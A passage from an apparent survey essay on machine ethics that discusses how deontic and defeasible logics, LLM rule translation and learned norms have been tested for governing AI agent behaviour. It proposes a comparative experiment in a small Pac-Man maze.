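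Park and colleagues also wrote 110 stories about conflicts. In one, someone has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday, but a family emergency takes them out of town. The models had to decide whether the person must still keep the promise. Adding "must" to the story made little difference to the answers and did not consistently make yes more likely. This task is closer to defeasible reasoning than the first one, because it involves judging whether an obligation still holds given new information. The word's small influence is mildly encouraging, but it does not show that the models judged the conflicts well.

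### From sentences to formal rules

Park and colleagues mention earlier systems, from 2018 onwards, that label sentences in contracts and regulations as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. A model that translates rulebooks into defeasible deontic logic must also determine which rules are exceptions and which have priority, and whether a payment is a response to a breach or a separate duty.

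Words like "must" are little help with these decisions, and some of the rules a program needs may not be in the text. In Neufeld's traffic example, a translator might have to use general knowledge to supply the rule that turning right counts as proceeding.

A theorem prover can find a contradiction between two translated rules, but not a mismatch between a formula and its English version, like the one in Bringsjord and colleagues' hospital example. If a language model misread everyday advice as an obligation, the resulting rules might still be consistent, and the prover would then not detect that the robot had a duty nobody intended to give it.

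Another option is to learn the rules from decisions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* includes an algorithm that extracts from data the arguments behind decisions, including the reasons that make a norm inapplicable. This avoids the ambiguities of English. But the algorithm can only find reasons that affected the decisions in its data, so it could easily miss an exception for a rare emergency.

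### Comparing the logics on the same task

In these experiments, researchers chose a logic first and then showed that it can work. None of the experiments compares a deontic logic without defeasible rules with a defeasible logic without deontic operators on the same task. Neufeld's baseline agent has no norms, Makarova and Abbas compare their algorithm with an exhaustive search, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare versions of one controller.

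Shea-Blymyer compares the two approaches by argument rather than by testing. The logic of agency used for the highway controller has trouble with obligations that nobody can fulfil. If every available cottage has a fence, the logic derives an obligation to have one, which contradicts the rule against fences. A person could still reason that the fence should at least be white. A defeasible rule could release the owner from the impossible duty, but Shea-Blymyer reports the objection that a broken norm would then be hard to distinguish from one that someone has permission to ignore. Defeasible deontic logic with separate tags and reparation chains was designed to answer this objection, and a test could show how well it does so in practice.

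The lack of comparisons is partly due to a shortage of software. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas observed in 2021 that most work on deontic logic had sought the right axioms, and that few researchers had built tools for checking a system's obligations. Work on groups of agents that follow norms relied on simulations. LogiKEy now makes it easy to run the same legal example through several deontic logics, but it doesn't use them to control an agent.

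A first test could use the small Pac-Man maze, which would need few resources. The rules would need to include an exception, a duty that arises after a violation, and a fact that the agent sometimes can't observe. The same learning agent could then play under each logic. The experimenters would have to decide in advance which moves count as violations, because a program that scored its own behaviour would find only the violations that its logic can express.
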